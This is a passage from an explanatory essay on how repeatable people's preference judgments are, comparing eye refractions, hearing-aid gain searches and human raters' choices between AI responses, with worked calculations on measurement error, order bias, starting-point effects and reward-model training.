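In one of their groups, people's spheres had a standard deviation of 1.62 D, and with an s of 0.20 D the formula gives 0.98. The same measurement error would give only 0.69 in a group whose spheres had a standard deviation of 0.30 D. The high correlation mostly reflects how much people's eyes differ, so a patient who wants to know whether their new lenses are right needs s.

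### What a different examiner changes

Mathebula and Rubin sent one woman in her late twenties to 50 experienced optometrists in and around Polokwane, South Africa, over six months. She told each that she had lost her glasses and that distant objects looked blurred. The optometrists did not know that she was part of a study or that colleagues had examined her.

Her eyes were difficult to refract. The right eye's average prescription was a sphere of −7.68 D with a cylinder of −4.50 D, and the left eye needed −4.59 D with a cylinder of −1.85 D. The right eye did not see perfectly even through a pinhole, which removes most blur. For that eye, two optometrists could differ by up to 1.71 D in spherical equivalent. Mathebula and Rubin give a limit of 0.75 D for the left eye, but the limit calculated from their reported variance of 0.162 is 1.12 D.

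A few optometrists accounted for much of the spread. One prescription for the right eye was 3.37 D from the group's average, counting sphere and cylinder together. When Mathebula and Rubin excluded a few results like this one, the limit for a difference in spherical equivalent fell to 0.97 D or less. The smaller figure better describes how closely most optometrists agree, but a patient usually sees only one optometrist and cannot tell whether that one is an outlier.

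MacKenzie (2008) did a similar study in the United Kingdom with 40 optometrists and a healthy 29-year-old man who needed almost no correction. Two optometrists' results would differ by no more than 0.78 D about 95% of the time. Mathebula and Rubin describe 0.78 D as the average difference, but MacKenzie's limits of −1.38 and −0.28 D correspond to a standard deviation of 0.28 D, which makes 0.78 D the 95% limit.

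These studies cannot show how much of the variation came from the optometrists, because the patient's eyes and answers may also have changed between visits. The German data have the same weakness, since the examiner and the day always changed together. A rough estimate comes from comparing studies. Variances of independent errors add, so if a patient's own results vary with an s of 0.19 D and results from different examiners vary with an s of 0.28 D, the examiners add

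√(0.28² − 0.19²) ≈ 0.21 D

which is about as much as the patient. This estimate compares different people tested in different ways. It may also overstate the examiners' share, because an examiner who sees the same patient again may remember the earlier result and unintentionally reproduce it.

Evidence from trained patients also suggests that examiners contribute to the variation. Shah and colleagues (2009) trained people to answer accurately during a refraction and had several optometrists examine them. According to Mathebula and Rubin, two optometrists could still differ by up to 0.75 D, nearly as much as for MacKenzie's patient. Better answers evidently did not remove the variation, although there were too few trained patients for a precise comparison.

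Examiners can reach different results from identical answers. Some stop at the most plus power that gives the best acuity, while others deliberately leave a little more or less. They may also differ in how well they relax the patient's focusing or balance the two eyes. Measurements by Gantz and colleagues imply that two examiners who approach the red-green test from opposite sides could finish more than two lens steps apart.

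### Why noisy answers can lead to a stable prescription

Light focuses on the retina at one lens power, and blur increases above and below it. Near that power, the patient often has to guess, but a wrong guess moves the lens to a power where the next comparison is easier. In the earlier cross-cylinder example, the eye needed +1.25 D of cylinder. If the lens is already at +1.25 D and the patient's guess leads the examiner to add 0.25 D, the next two views have +1.00 D and +2.00 D. These are wrong by 0.25 D and 0.75 D, so the patient will probably choose the first, which returns the lens to +1.25 D.

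A simple model shows how strong this correction can be. Suppose the examiner keeps adjusting the lens indefinitely in steps of 0.25 D. At the right power, the patient guesses. One step away, the patient picks the right direction 90% of the time, two steps away 99% of the time, and three steps away always. Over many answers, the lens is exactly right 45% of the time and within one step 95% of the time. The standard deviation of its power is 0.21 D. So nearly half of the answers are guesses, yet the result is about as stable as a real prescription. The probabilities are invented, so the match with the German data is a coincidence, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers.

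The examiner's repeat checks also reduce the effect of wrong answers. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time.

The objective starting measurement also makes patients' answers look more repeatable than they are. If an examiner starts from a good measurement and changes it by only a step or two, the prescription will repeat well even if the patient answers at random. The optometrists in the German clinic could see the autorefractor reading, a second machine's measurement and the patient's old prescription. In the self-refraction study, the starting point for all three runs also came from a machine reading. Even Ohlendorf and colleagues' examiners, who could not see the numbers, started from the same machine measurement each time.

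A good starting value helps the patient by preventing large errors, but it also means that an s of 0.21 D describes the whole examination, including the machine. Mathebula and Rubin's patient had lost her glasses, so her optometrists had no old prescription to start from, and their results varied much more. Her eyes were also unusually hard to refract, so the missing glasses may not explain the difference. To measure the contribution of patients' answers alone, researchers would have to start each refraction at a random lens power and hide that power from the examiner, as Yun and colleagues did with hearing-aid gains.

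### What a hearing-aid search has instead

Unlike glasses, where only one lens power focuses the image on the retina, hearing aids can make speech audible at many different gains. Nelson and colleagues found that the gain their listeners chose had little effect on how well they understood speech. A listener can therefore move several decibels away from an earlier choice without understanding fewer words. Preferences also involve several qualities, such as clarity, comfort and loudness, and the two listeners with competing favourite settings in Franck and colleagues' study show that there may be more than one good setting.

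Suppose the same model has weaker correction. The steps are 5 dB, and the listener moves back towards their favourite 60% of the time from one step away, 70% from two, 80% from three, 90% from four and always from five. The setting then lies within one step of the favourite only 66% of the time, and its standard deviation is 7.9 dB, or 1.6 steps, compared with 0.8 steps in the lens example. This listener has a single fixed favourite and never loses concentration, so the search is less repeatable only because the wrong settings sound almost as good.

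The prescription formula gives an audiologist an objective starting point, but unlike an autorefractor reading, that starting point is the same for everyone with the same audiogram. Starting every search at the formula's gains would make the results more similar, but some of that similarity would come from the formula instead of the listener.

Yun and colleagues' results suggest that collecting more answers is not enough to make listeners' choices repeatable. Their listeners made 50 adjustments per run, and averaging the last 40 should have removed much of the random error. In simulations, this average was closer to the listener's true favourite than the last adjustment was, but the simulated listeners had a fixed favourite and made independent errors. Yun and colleagues suggest that real listeners' preferences may change during or between runs, and that fatigue or a poor understanding of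 the task may also have contributed. If someone attends to clarity throughout one run and to comfort throughout the next, averaging within each run does not remove the difference between the runs.

The comparison with lenses is somewhat unfair to the hearing studies. Yun and colleagues' listeners had to find six gains from random starting points with no objective measurement, whereas the optometrists had to find three numbers and usually started near the right ones. Kuk and Pape's search involved only two gains and gave more consistent results. Salvador-Roger and colleagues' eye-care study also gave more consistent results. Its patients turned a dial much as Yun's listeners did, but they started from a measurement of the eye and had letters to read.

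It is also unclear how much the variation matters to listeners. A researcher could test this by having each listener compare the settings from their two runs blind, several times and in both orders. If the listener has no consistent preference, the two settings are equally good, and the audiologist can use either. If the listener consistently prefers one, at least one of the runs did not produce the best setting.

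## Whether raters of AI responses make the same choice twice

An optometrist can tolerate a few wrong answers because the next comparison tends to correct them. AI developers often collect a single answer for each pair of responses, so the reward model learns from that answer whether or not the rater would give it again. Developers could check by asking the same rater twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference data sets seldom contain a response that the same person rated more than once.

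### The same comparisons three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains one of the few direct tests. The researchers wanted to know whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it remembers things about them. The 87 participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with personal details. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer with access to these details and one without. Participants then said which answer they would prefer to receive and whether it was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were "about the same". Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings.

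| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the 24 changed answers may not be full reversals, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. A switch from "much" to "slightly" still counted as the same choice.

With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and the range is wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Strong preferences should be easier to repeat than slight ones, but a gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in six even if they were no easier. The slight preferences are hard to tell from guesses, since someone who tossed a coin for each of the 29 pairs would match at least 17 earlier answers 23% of the time.

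If raters favoured one response in every pair with the same fixed probability, 68% agreement would mean that they chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is only a rough guide because pairs differ. Raters would also repeat themselves 68% of the time if they had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and, having no preference on the other 64%, chose at random. The calculation also assumes that the two choices are independent, but a rater who remembers the first choice may repeat it out of habit, and one whose needs have changed may now prefer the other response.

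The difference between these two cases affects how well a reward model can do. The team trained and tested its own model only on "much better" pairs, and it predicted 72.8% of participants' choices, which the team describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own choices. But 73.9% is not necessarily a ceiling, because both the first choice and the repeat contain error. If raters picked their favourite with the same probability on every pair, a model that always predicted the favourite would match about 85% of recorded choices. The ceiling would be as low as 73.9% only if raters' choices were a mixture of firm preferences and coin tosses.

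Raters may repeat their choices less often on ordinary pairs than on these, because for each participant, an AI model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the personal details made the largest difference.

### Inconsistent scores in two public data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers work out how to combine raters' answers, they should check whether the answers reflect preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

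- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form differently next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when the rater misreads the question.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though the rater may not have fully settled on it.

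Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to help with a request. They used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

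Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical responses, and a rater may have good reason to score two different responses differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs contained one request that was more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, by the definitions in the paper's appendix, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as a consistent rater should.

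In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. A rater's two scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

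These numbers do not show how common each type is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on their judgment of the content. They called a swing a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain it, and they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that group. But a rater could give a greeting 50 one day because it was unremarkable and 100 another day because nothing was wrong with it. The same rater might still choose it over a rude reply every time, so a 50-point swing in scores need not reverse any paired comparison.

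The clearest evidence comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average score for the reactor request differed by 15 points between the two wordings, so the wording moved many raters in the same direction. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less, so the differences between each rater's scores look more like random error.

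Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what would change if a developer removed inconsistent raters. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they calculated a ratio for each rater and type of harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores for that type of harm/average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

If a rater's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 300 and random sets of that rater's scores have a variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a type of harm as across unrelated requests.

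The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The abstract also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

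It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Requests involving the same type of harm can range from mild to severe, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them has a higher variance than one who gives them all 100. Strict raters whose scores cluster near the top of the scale may therefore look more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. A developer who used this ratio could remove lenient or discerning raters instead of unreliable ones.

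Screening raters by background would not work either, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. The type of harm mattered more than who the rater was.

### One person's inconsistency and disagreement between people

Two raters can each be consistent and still disagree every time, for example if one always prefers short answers and the other long ones. Researchers do not always distinguish this kind of disagreement from inconsistency within one rater. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high inconsistency among qualified human evaluators. But the researchers showed each pair to one person in one order and to a different person in the reverse order, so that nobody could answer from memory. The mismatches may therefore reflect stable differences of opinion.

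Studies that measure both kinds of agreement often use kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With chance agreement of 50%, the 68% agreement in the memory study corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers scored 30 answers from an AI assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five of the answers appeared twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers checked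 six chatbots' advice on back-related leg pain against clinical guidelines.

| Task | Same person twice | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the drug-discovery assistant | 82% identical, κ = 0.69 | κ = 0.54 |
| Scoring similarity from 1 to 5 | Always within one point | α = 0.33 to 0.61 |
| Checking advice against guidelines | κ = 0.70 to 1.00 | κ = 0.54 to 0.85 |

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is another measure that corrects for chance. Two random scores on a five-point scale would fall within one point of each other only 52% of the time, so the raters who scored similarity were clearly not guessing.

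People mostly agreed with themselves more than with one another, though for one of the six chatbots the two reviewers agreed with each other slightly more. Self-agreement was higher than in the memory study, perhaps because the raters had explicit criteria. Raters may also have remembered their first ratings, since the five repeated answers in the drug-discovery study were part of the same set of 35. To reduce this risk, a rater in *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* waited four weeks before scoring 20 answers again in a new random order.

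The average of many inconsistent answers can still be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's comparisons of different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.97 to 0.98. If two single judgments of the same item correlate at 0.36, the averages of two sets of 50 such judgments correlate at about 0.97. A developer can therefore learn which response a group prefers even from inconsistent raters, if enough of them judge the same thing. But high reliability does not rule out a bias that the raters share.

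### No preference, an unclear question or a change of mind

If a rater answers the same question differently the second time, the two answers don't show why, but four answers would show more. Suppose a rater compares responses A and B twice on Monday and twice on Thursday, with other comparisons in between. A rater who has changed their mind between the two days will choose one response both times on Monday and the other both times on Thursday. A rater with no preference will produce all 16 possible sequences equally often, and so will show this pattern only one time in eight. A rater who finds the question unclear may become consistent when the developer splits it into two, such as which response is more accurate and which is kinder.

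None of the studies above used this design, so their evidence is indirect. A lack of preference may explain the "slightly better" answers in the memory study. It explains the "much better" answers less well, because participants who did not care could have chosen "about the same". Yet 12 of the 46 "much better" answers changed within three days. Some participants may have changed their minds, perhaps because they wanted a detailed answer one day and a quick one another. The study had no same-day repeats for comparison.

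There is stronger evidence that unclear questions make ratings inconsistent. Granqvist and colleagues asked experts whether the AI assistant had done less than it should, more than it should or the right amount. One expert marked 1 answer out of 30 as too little and another marked 13, which suggests that they read the instruction differently. When the experts rated completeness, they had notes on what each answer should contain, and they agreed much more (κ = 0.63). An unclear question can also make one person's ratings inconsistent. A PRISM rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

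Raters' explanations are not a reliable guide to what they prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the website showed the rejected response and said the person had chosen it. In 91% of these 200 trials, the person did not object. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When the website showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

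Wu takes this as evidence that people construct their preferences during the task. The experiment doesn't support going that far, because nobody made the same comparison twice. Participants may have forgotten the exact text, or noticed the switch and not reported it. Some sign of awareness appeared in 40% of them. Still, a developer who asks for written reasons cannot assume that a sensible explanation means a stable preference.

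Repeating comparisons is a better check and costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to estimate consistency across a large group but not to judge an individual. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true agreement is 68% would usually score between 50% and 90%, and could be mistaken for someone who is guessing.

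### How random and directional errors affect a reward model

Suppose raters would choose response A over response B 95% of the time if they always paid attention. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means a reward gap of

ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

If 30% of the answers are random, half of those still favour A, so the observed share is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

and the inferred gap is ln(0.815/0.185) = 1.48. The gap is only about half its true size, but A still wins. Random answers pull the share towards 50% and never past it.

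An error that always favours the weaker response can reverse the result. The table compares a case where 30% of answers are random with one where 30% always favour B, perhaps because B is longer.

| True share choosing A | True gap | Gap with 30% random answers | Gap with 30% always choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.32 |

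The strong preference holds until about 47% of the answers are biased, but the 60% preference reverses once more than one in six are biased. If the developer randomises which response comes first, a habit of picking the first one becomes random error, though a habit of picking the longer one is still a bias.

Random error can also distort a reward model if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose raters value accuracy and good layout equally, with a true reward gap of 2.94 for each. They judge layout without error, but they choose at random on accuracy 30% of the time because they cannot check the facts. The model then learns a gap of 2.94 for layout and 1.48 for accuracy. If the total reward is the sum of the two, the model will score a wrong answer with good layout 1.46 higher than a correct one with poor layout, although raters would value them equally.

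Wu measured the effect of random error by training reward models on 160,800 comparisons and swapping the winner and loser in some of them. In a small model (86 million parameters), the average reward gap fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, close to the 15% that 30% random answers produce in the worked example. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the same drop took about 33% wrong labels. The developer might not notice the damage, because accuracy at predicting the winner barely changes while the gaps shrink. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

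Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the small model's picks were no better than random. But the scores it gave those picks still rose as the number of responses increased.

When Wu swapped every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, almost no useful signal remained. Swapping the labels in the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Raters who guess on close pairs would do less harm than the first test suggests, since half of their guesses would be right. That test is closer to having raters who always choose the worse of two similar responses.

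### Whom a rater speaks for

Participants in the memory study judged answers to their own questions, much as patients judge their own sight or hearing, so uncertainty about whose preferences to report cannot explain their inconsistency. Most raters, however, judge responses meant for other people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that these raters can have.

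In the first, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A reliable rater in this role gives the answers the developer would give, so a rater who repeats a mistake is consistent but unreliable. The 75% threshold can also be too strict, because a rater and a researcher who share the same favourites but each pick them only 80% of the time will agree on just 68% of pairs.

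In the second role, raters provide evidence about something the developer does not know. If the unknown is a fact, a reliable rater gets it right, and agreement between informed raters is a useful but imperfect sign of that. If the unknown is, for example, what the public finds offensive, disagreement between raters is part of the answer, so Coyne advises against using agreement to validate such ratings. A developer can instead check whether another representative sample divides in about the same proportions.

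In the third role, raters have authority to decide for the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to let it decide. There may be no correct answer to check its decisions against. A member who votes differently after hearing new arguments is not being unreliable. But if the same group votes again a few days later, with nothing new to consider, and the majority changes, the developer has little reason to treat either vote as the public's decision.

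Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne notes that this does not specify whether they should apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Coyne recommends separating these judgments and choosing raters and instructions to suit each one. Otherwise, a rater who applies company policy to one pair and personal judgment to the next may look inconsistent despite having firm views on both.

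## How order, starting point and expectation shift choices

People can also make the same choice every time for a reason unrelated to the options. They may favour the sound they heard last, stay close to the gain they started from, or prefer a hearing aid because someone called it new. Extra answers will have the same bias, so the clinician or developer has to change the procedure.

### Order

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, observed that people comparing two weights judged them differently depending on which they lifted first. Researchers call this a time-order error. It also occurs in hearing, vision and taste, for qualities such as loudness and brightness, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*.

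Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, use a model in which people do not compare two sensations directly. They blend each one with an internal reference level, roughly what they are used to, and compare the blends. Hellström and colleagues studied durations, but the arithmetic can illustrate loudness as well. If the two sounds have levels x₁ and x₂, the reference level is r and the weights are s₁ and s₂, a simple version is

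perceived difference = [s₂x₂ + (1 − s₂)r] − [s₁x₁ + (1 − s₁)r]

Suppose r is 60 dB and the listener gives the first sound a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.9, perhaps because the first has partly faded from memory. Two identical sounds at 70 dB then produce blends of 67 and 69 dB, so the second seems 2 dB louder. At 50 dB the blends are 53 and 51 dB, so the second seems 2 dB quieter. A listener who prefers more volume would therefore favour the second sound in a loud passage and the first in a quiet one. An analyst looking for a constant bias towards the second sound would miss this effect because it reverses with level.

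Now suppose the sounds differ, at 70 and 75 dB. The louder one seems 6.5 dB louder if it comes second but 1.5 dB louder if it comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 4 dB, and the reference level cancels out. Whitmer and colleagues always played the adjusted sound second, so their preference thresholds might have been different if they had played it first.

The usual remedy is to repeat each pair in reverse order and count only the preferences that stay the same. Folkeard, Van Eeckhoutte and colleagues (2021), in *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes*, did this with 15 people wearing a hearing aid that vibrates the eardrum directly. The listeners heard a passage through two programs, one that amplified sounds up to about 10,000 Hz and one with no output above 5,000 Hz, and could choose either or declare no preference. The study counted the same choice in both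 orders as a strong preference, and one choice plus one "no preference" as a weak one. The last column of the table shows the results expected if all 15 had guessed, using the three answers equally often.

| Answers in the two orders | Listeners | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Full range both times | 2 | 1.7 |
| Narrow range both times | 1 | 1.7 |
| Full range once, no preference once | 6 | 3.3 |
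| Narrow range once, no preference once | 0 | 3.3 |
| No preference twice, or opposite choices | 6 | 5.0 |

Only three listeners kept the same preference after the reversal, about as many as guessing would produce. But eight people leaned towards the full range and only one towards the narrow range, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The group probably leaned towards the full range, but the test could not show which individuals did. The difference between the programs was also large enough to matter, because listeners scored 25 percentage points higher with the full range when detecting the final "s" in plural words.

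The last row combines listeners who twice declared no preference with listeners who both times picked whichever program came second, and so chose a different program each time. A researcher who wants to measure order bias has to count the two groups separately.

Repeating each question with the options in reverse order detects a habit of choosing by position better than it detects guessing. In a forced choice, a person with no preference who always picks whichever option comes second never chooses the same option both times. If that person picks the second option 80% of the time, the two answers match in 32% of pairs, and with pure guessing they match in 50%. The clinician also has to ask every question twice.

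*Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference* instead kept all the answers and balanced them by swapping the two settings' buttons between rounds. The 35 participants who completed four rounds had each arrangement twice. The others completed five, so they had one arrangement three times and any bias towards one button could not cancel completely. Participants could also switch between the settings while a 30-second recording looped, which made the comparison less dependent on memory.

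The idea that order affects patients' lens choices rests on clinical lore. In *Which is better*, the optometrist Bowling describes an indecisive patient with cataracts who kept answering "one", then phoned that evening to say she was now certain it was "two". Bowling has since replaced the numbers with letters, film stars and cars to keep patients' attention. New labels may help a patient stay alert, but they don't change the order of the lenses. An examiner who suspects a patient is repeating an answer out of habit could show the same two cross-cylinder views again in reverse order.

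Merely alternating the order from one comparison to the next could mislead the examiner. If a patient always answers "two", the examiner would raise the cylinder power, then lower it, then raise it again. This looks like the alternation between neighbouring powers that examiners normally take as the sign to stop.

In trials where people wear hearing aids at home, they try the two options weeks apart, and first-time users tend to prefer the more recent one. Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024), in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, excluded first-time users for this reason. In an earlier pair of experiments, audiologists gave 40 people two identical fittings, and each person wore one for two weeks and then the other for two weeks. Of the 16 first-time users, 13 preferred the second fitting, one preferred the first and two had no preference. The 24 experienced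 users showed no such pattern.

A likely explanation is that first-time users were still getting used to amplified sound, so whichever fitting they wore in the second fortnight would have seemed better. Repeating the comparison in reverse order cannot fix this, because participants are no longer new users by then. Researchers can have half the participants try the fittings in each order, which protects the group average but not the individual's choice, or wait until people are used to their aids. Wu and colleagues required at least six months' experience. Of their 22 participants with a preference, 12 chose the first fitting and 10 the second. This shows no sign of an order effect, but with so few people the true share choosing the first could be anywhere from about 32% to 76%.

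Raters usually see two AI responses together and can reread both, so fading memory should matter less than with sounds. They may still favour the one they read first. A developer can allow for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and b is the advantage of coming first, then

P(A chosen when first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + b)))

P(A chosen when second) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − b)))

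Suppose d and b are both 1. A b of 1 is a strong bias that would lead raters to pick the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. The table shows the results different procedures would give.

| Procedure | Share choosing A | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 88% | 2.0 |
| A always second | 50% | 0 |
| Random order | 69% | 0.8 |
| Both orders, matching answers only | 88% | 2.0 |

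Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring either response, but it makes the better one look less superior than it is. With matching answers only, b cancels out exactly, because the odds of choosing A twice instead of B twice are

exp(d + b) × exp(d − b) = exp(2d)

The inferred gap is therefore twice the true one, and the developer has to halve it. Half the pairs also drop out in this example. The calculation assumes the two answers are independent, which fails if raters remember their first choice. Fitting b together with the rewards recovers the true gap of 1 from randomly ordered comparisons and uses every answer.

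The hearing studies cannot show how large b is for people reading chatbot answers. Developers can find out from existing records by counting how often raters chose the response in the first position. With 10,000 randomly ordered comparisons, even a lean of about 51.4% to 48.6% would usually be detectable. This count would reveal a shared lean even if different people saw the two orders, as in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Raters with opposite leans would cancel each other out, so developers should also count each rater's choices separately.

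### Starting point

When people adjust a setting themselves, the result depends on where they start. In *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) gave 22 experienced users hearing aids that started either 6 dB above or 6 dB below the gain prescribed by NAL-NL1, the predecessor of NAL-NL2. The participants wore the aids in daily life for 10 to 14 days and used the volume control to train them towards the gain they preferred, then repeated the process from the other starting point.

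The researchers set starting points 12 dB apart, and the participants' preferred gains ended about 9 dB apart, so about three quarters of the initial difference remained.

This figure comes mainly from 12 of the 22 participants, because several of the others may have reached the upper or lower limit of the aid's range. If those people wanted the largest changes, leaving them out overstates how strongly the starting point influenced the group's choices. Still, a 9 dB difference is large compared with the preference thresholds that Whitmer and colleagues measured.

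There are two ways to explain the result. The first is that each listener has a favourite gain but stops short of it:

final gain = start + m × (favourite − start)

Here m is the share of the distance from the starting point to the favourite setting that the listener covers. If starting points 12 dB apart lead to final settings 9 dB apart, m is 0.25. A listener whose favourite is 8 dB below the formula would then stop at +2.5 dB when starting from +6 dB, and at −6.5 dB when starting from −6 dB, for an average of −2 dB. Averaging searches from both sides cancels the difference between the starting points, but the audiologist would still conclude that the listener wants 2 dB less gain instead of 8 dB less.

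The other explanation is that listeners accept a range of gains and stop as soon as they enter it. Those who start above the range stop at the top, and those who start below it stop at the bottom. If so, both settings suit them, and they have no single preferred gain to find.

*The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments* (Keidser, Dillon and Convery, 2008) provides evidence for a range of preferred settings. In the laboratory, 24 people with hearing loss adjusted bass, treble and overall gain in 12 listening situations, starting from two different settings. The starting setting affected the result, most strongly at low pitches and in people whose hearing loss was similar at all pitches. Half of the listeners then compared three settings from the preferred range, ten times per pair. Of these listeners, 83% could reliably tell apart the settings produced by the two starting points,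 but only 25% reliably preferred one of them.

In a group of 12, those percentages are ten people and three people. Most of them could hear the starting point's effect and did not mind it. The few with a reliable preference were less influenced by the starting point, as one would expect if they had a narrower range.

Keidser and colleagues advise starting from an appropriate prescription. The starting point still biases the listener's choice, but towards a sensible value instead of an arbitrary one. This can also make the prescription look better than it is, since people who start there tend to finish nearby.

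A later study shows how hard such a result is to interpret. According to AudiologyOnline, experienced users whose aids started at the NAL-NL1 gains trained them to only about 2 dB below the formula, though the aids allowed changes of up to 16 dB in either direction. The users ended up with 7 to 8 dB more gain than they had used for years. The researchers discuss the objection that the users may hardly have trained the aids. They cite usage logs and doubt that the starting point explains much of the result.

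The participants' old gain was 9 to 10 dB below the formula's. If they had wanted it back and had moved a quarter of the way towards it, as in the simple model, they would have ended about 2.4 dB below the formula, which is close to what happened. They may therefore have come to like the formula's gain, or they may have been slowly returning to their old one. Starting half of them at their old gain would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

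Experience before a test can act like a starting point too. The listeners in Folkeard and colleagues' study had worn the full-range program for at least four weeks before they compared it with the narrow one. Some of their tendency to prefer the full range may have come from familiarity, and reversing the order within the test would not remove that effect.

The closest counterpart in AI ratings is a rater who edits a draft. Suppose a developer gives half of the raters a 400-word draft and the other half a 100-word draft with the same content, and asks everyone to edit it to the length they prefer. If the raters behaved like Mueller and colleagues' participants, the two sets of edited answers would still differ by about 225 words. A developer who gave everyone the long draft would wrongly conclude that people like long answers.

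Raters who only choose between two responses have no starting point to move away from, but their options are limited to what the current chatbot produces. If it always writes long answers, raters can't show that they want a much shorter one by choosing between them. A trainable hearing aid's limited range is a similar constraint. Drawing some responses from other models, as Melikidze and colleagues did, widens the range.

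### Expectation

Wu and colleagues tested whether a thorough fitting would make people like their hearing aids more even if it didn't change the sound. They told 30 experienced users, with an average age of 68, that the study compared two ways of fitting hearing aids. One took 45 minutes to an hour. The audiologist asked about the participant's listening needs, tested their tolerance of noise and loud sounds and their understanding of speech in noise, checked the sound in the ear with a small microphone, and adjusted the aids until the participant was satisfied. The other took about five minutes and used only the hearing test. The participant watched the gains change on a screen without wearing the aids.

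Both fittings were fake. During a break, the audiologist replaced the aids from the fitting with another pair, whose settings had not changed since the first visit. Each participant wore this pair for three weeks after each fitting. Measurements in the ear confirmed that the average amplification was nearly the same in the two periods.

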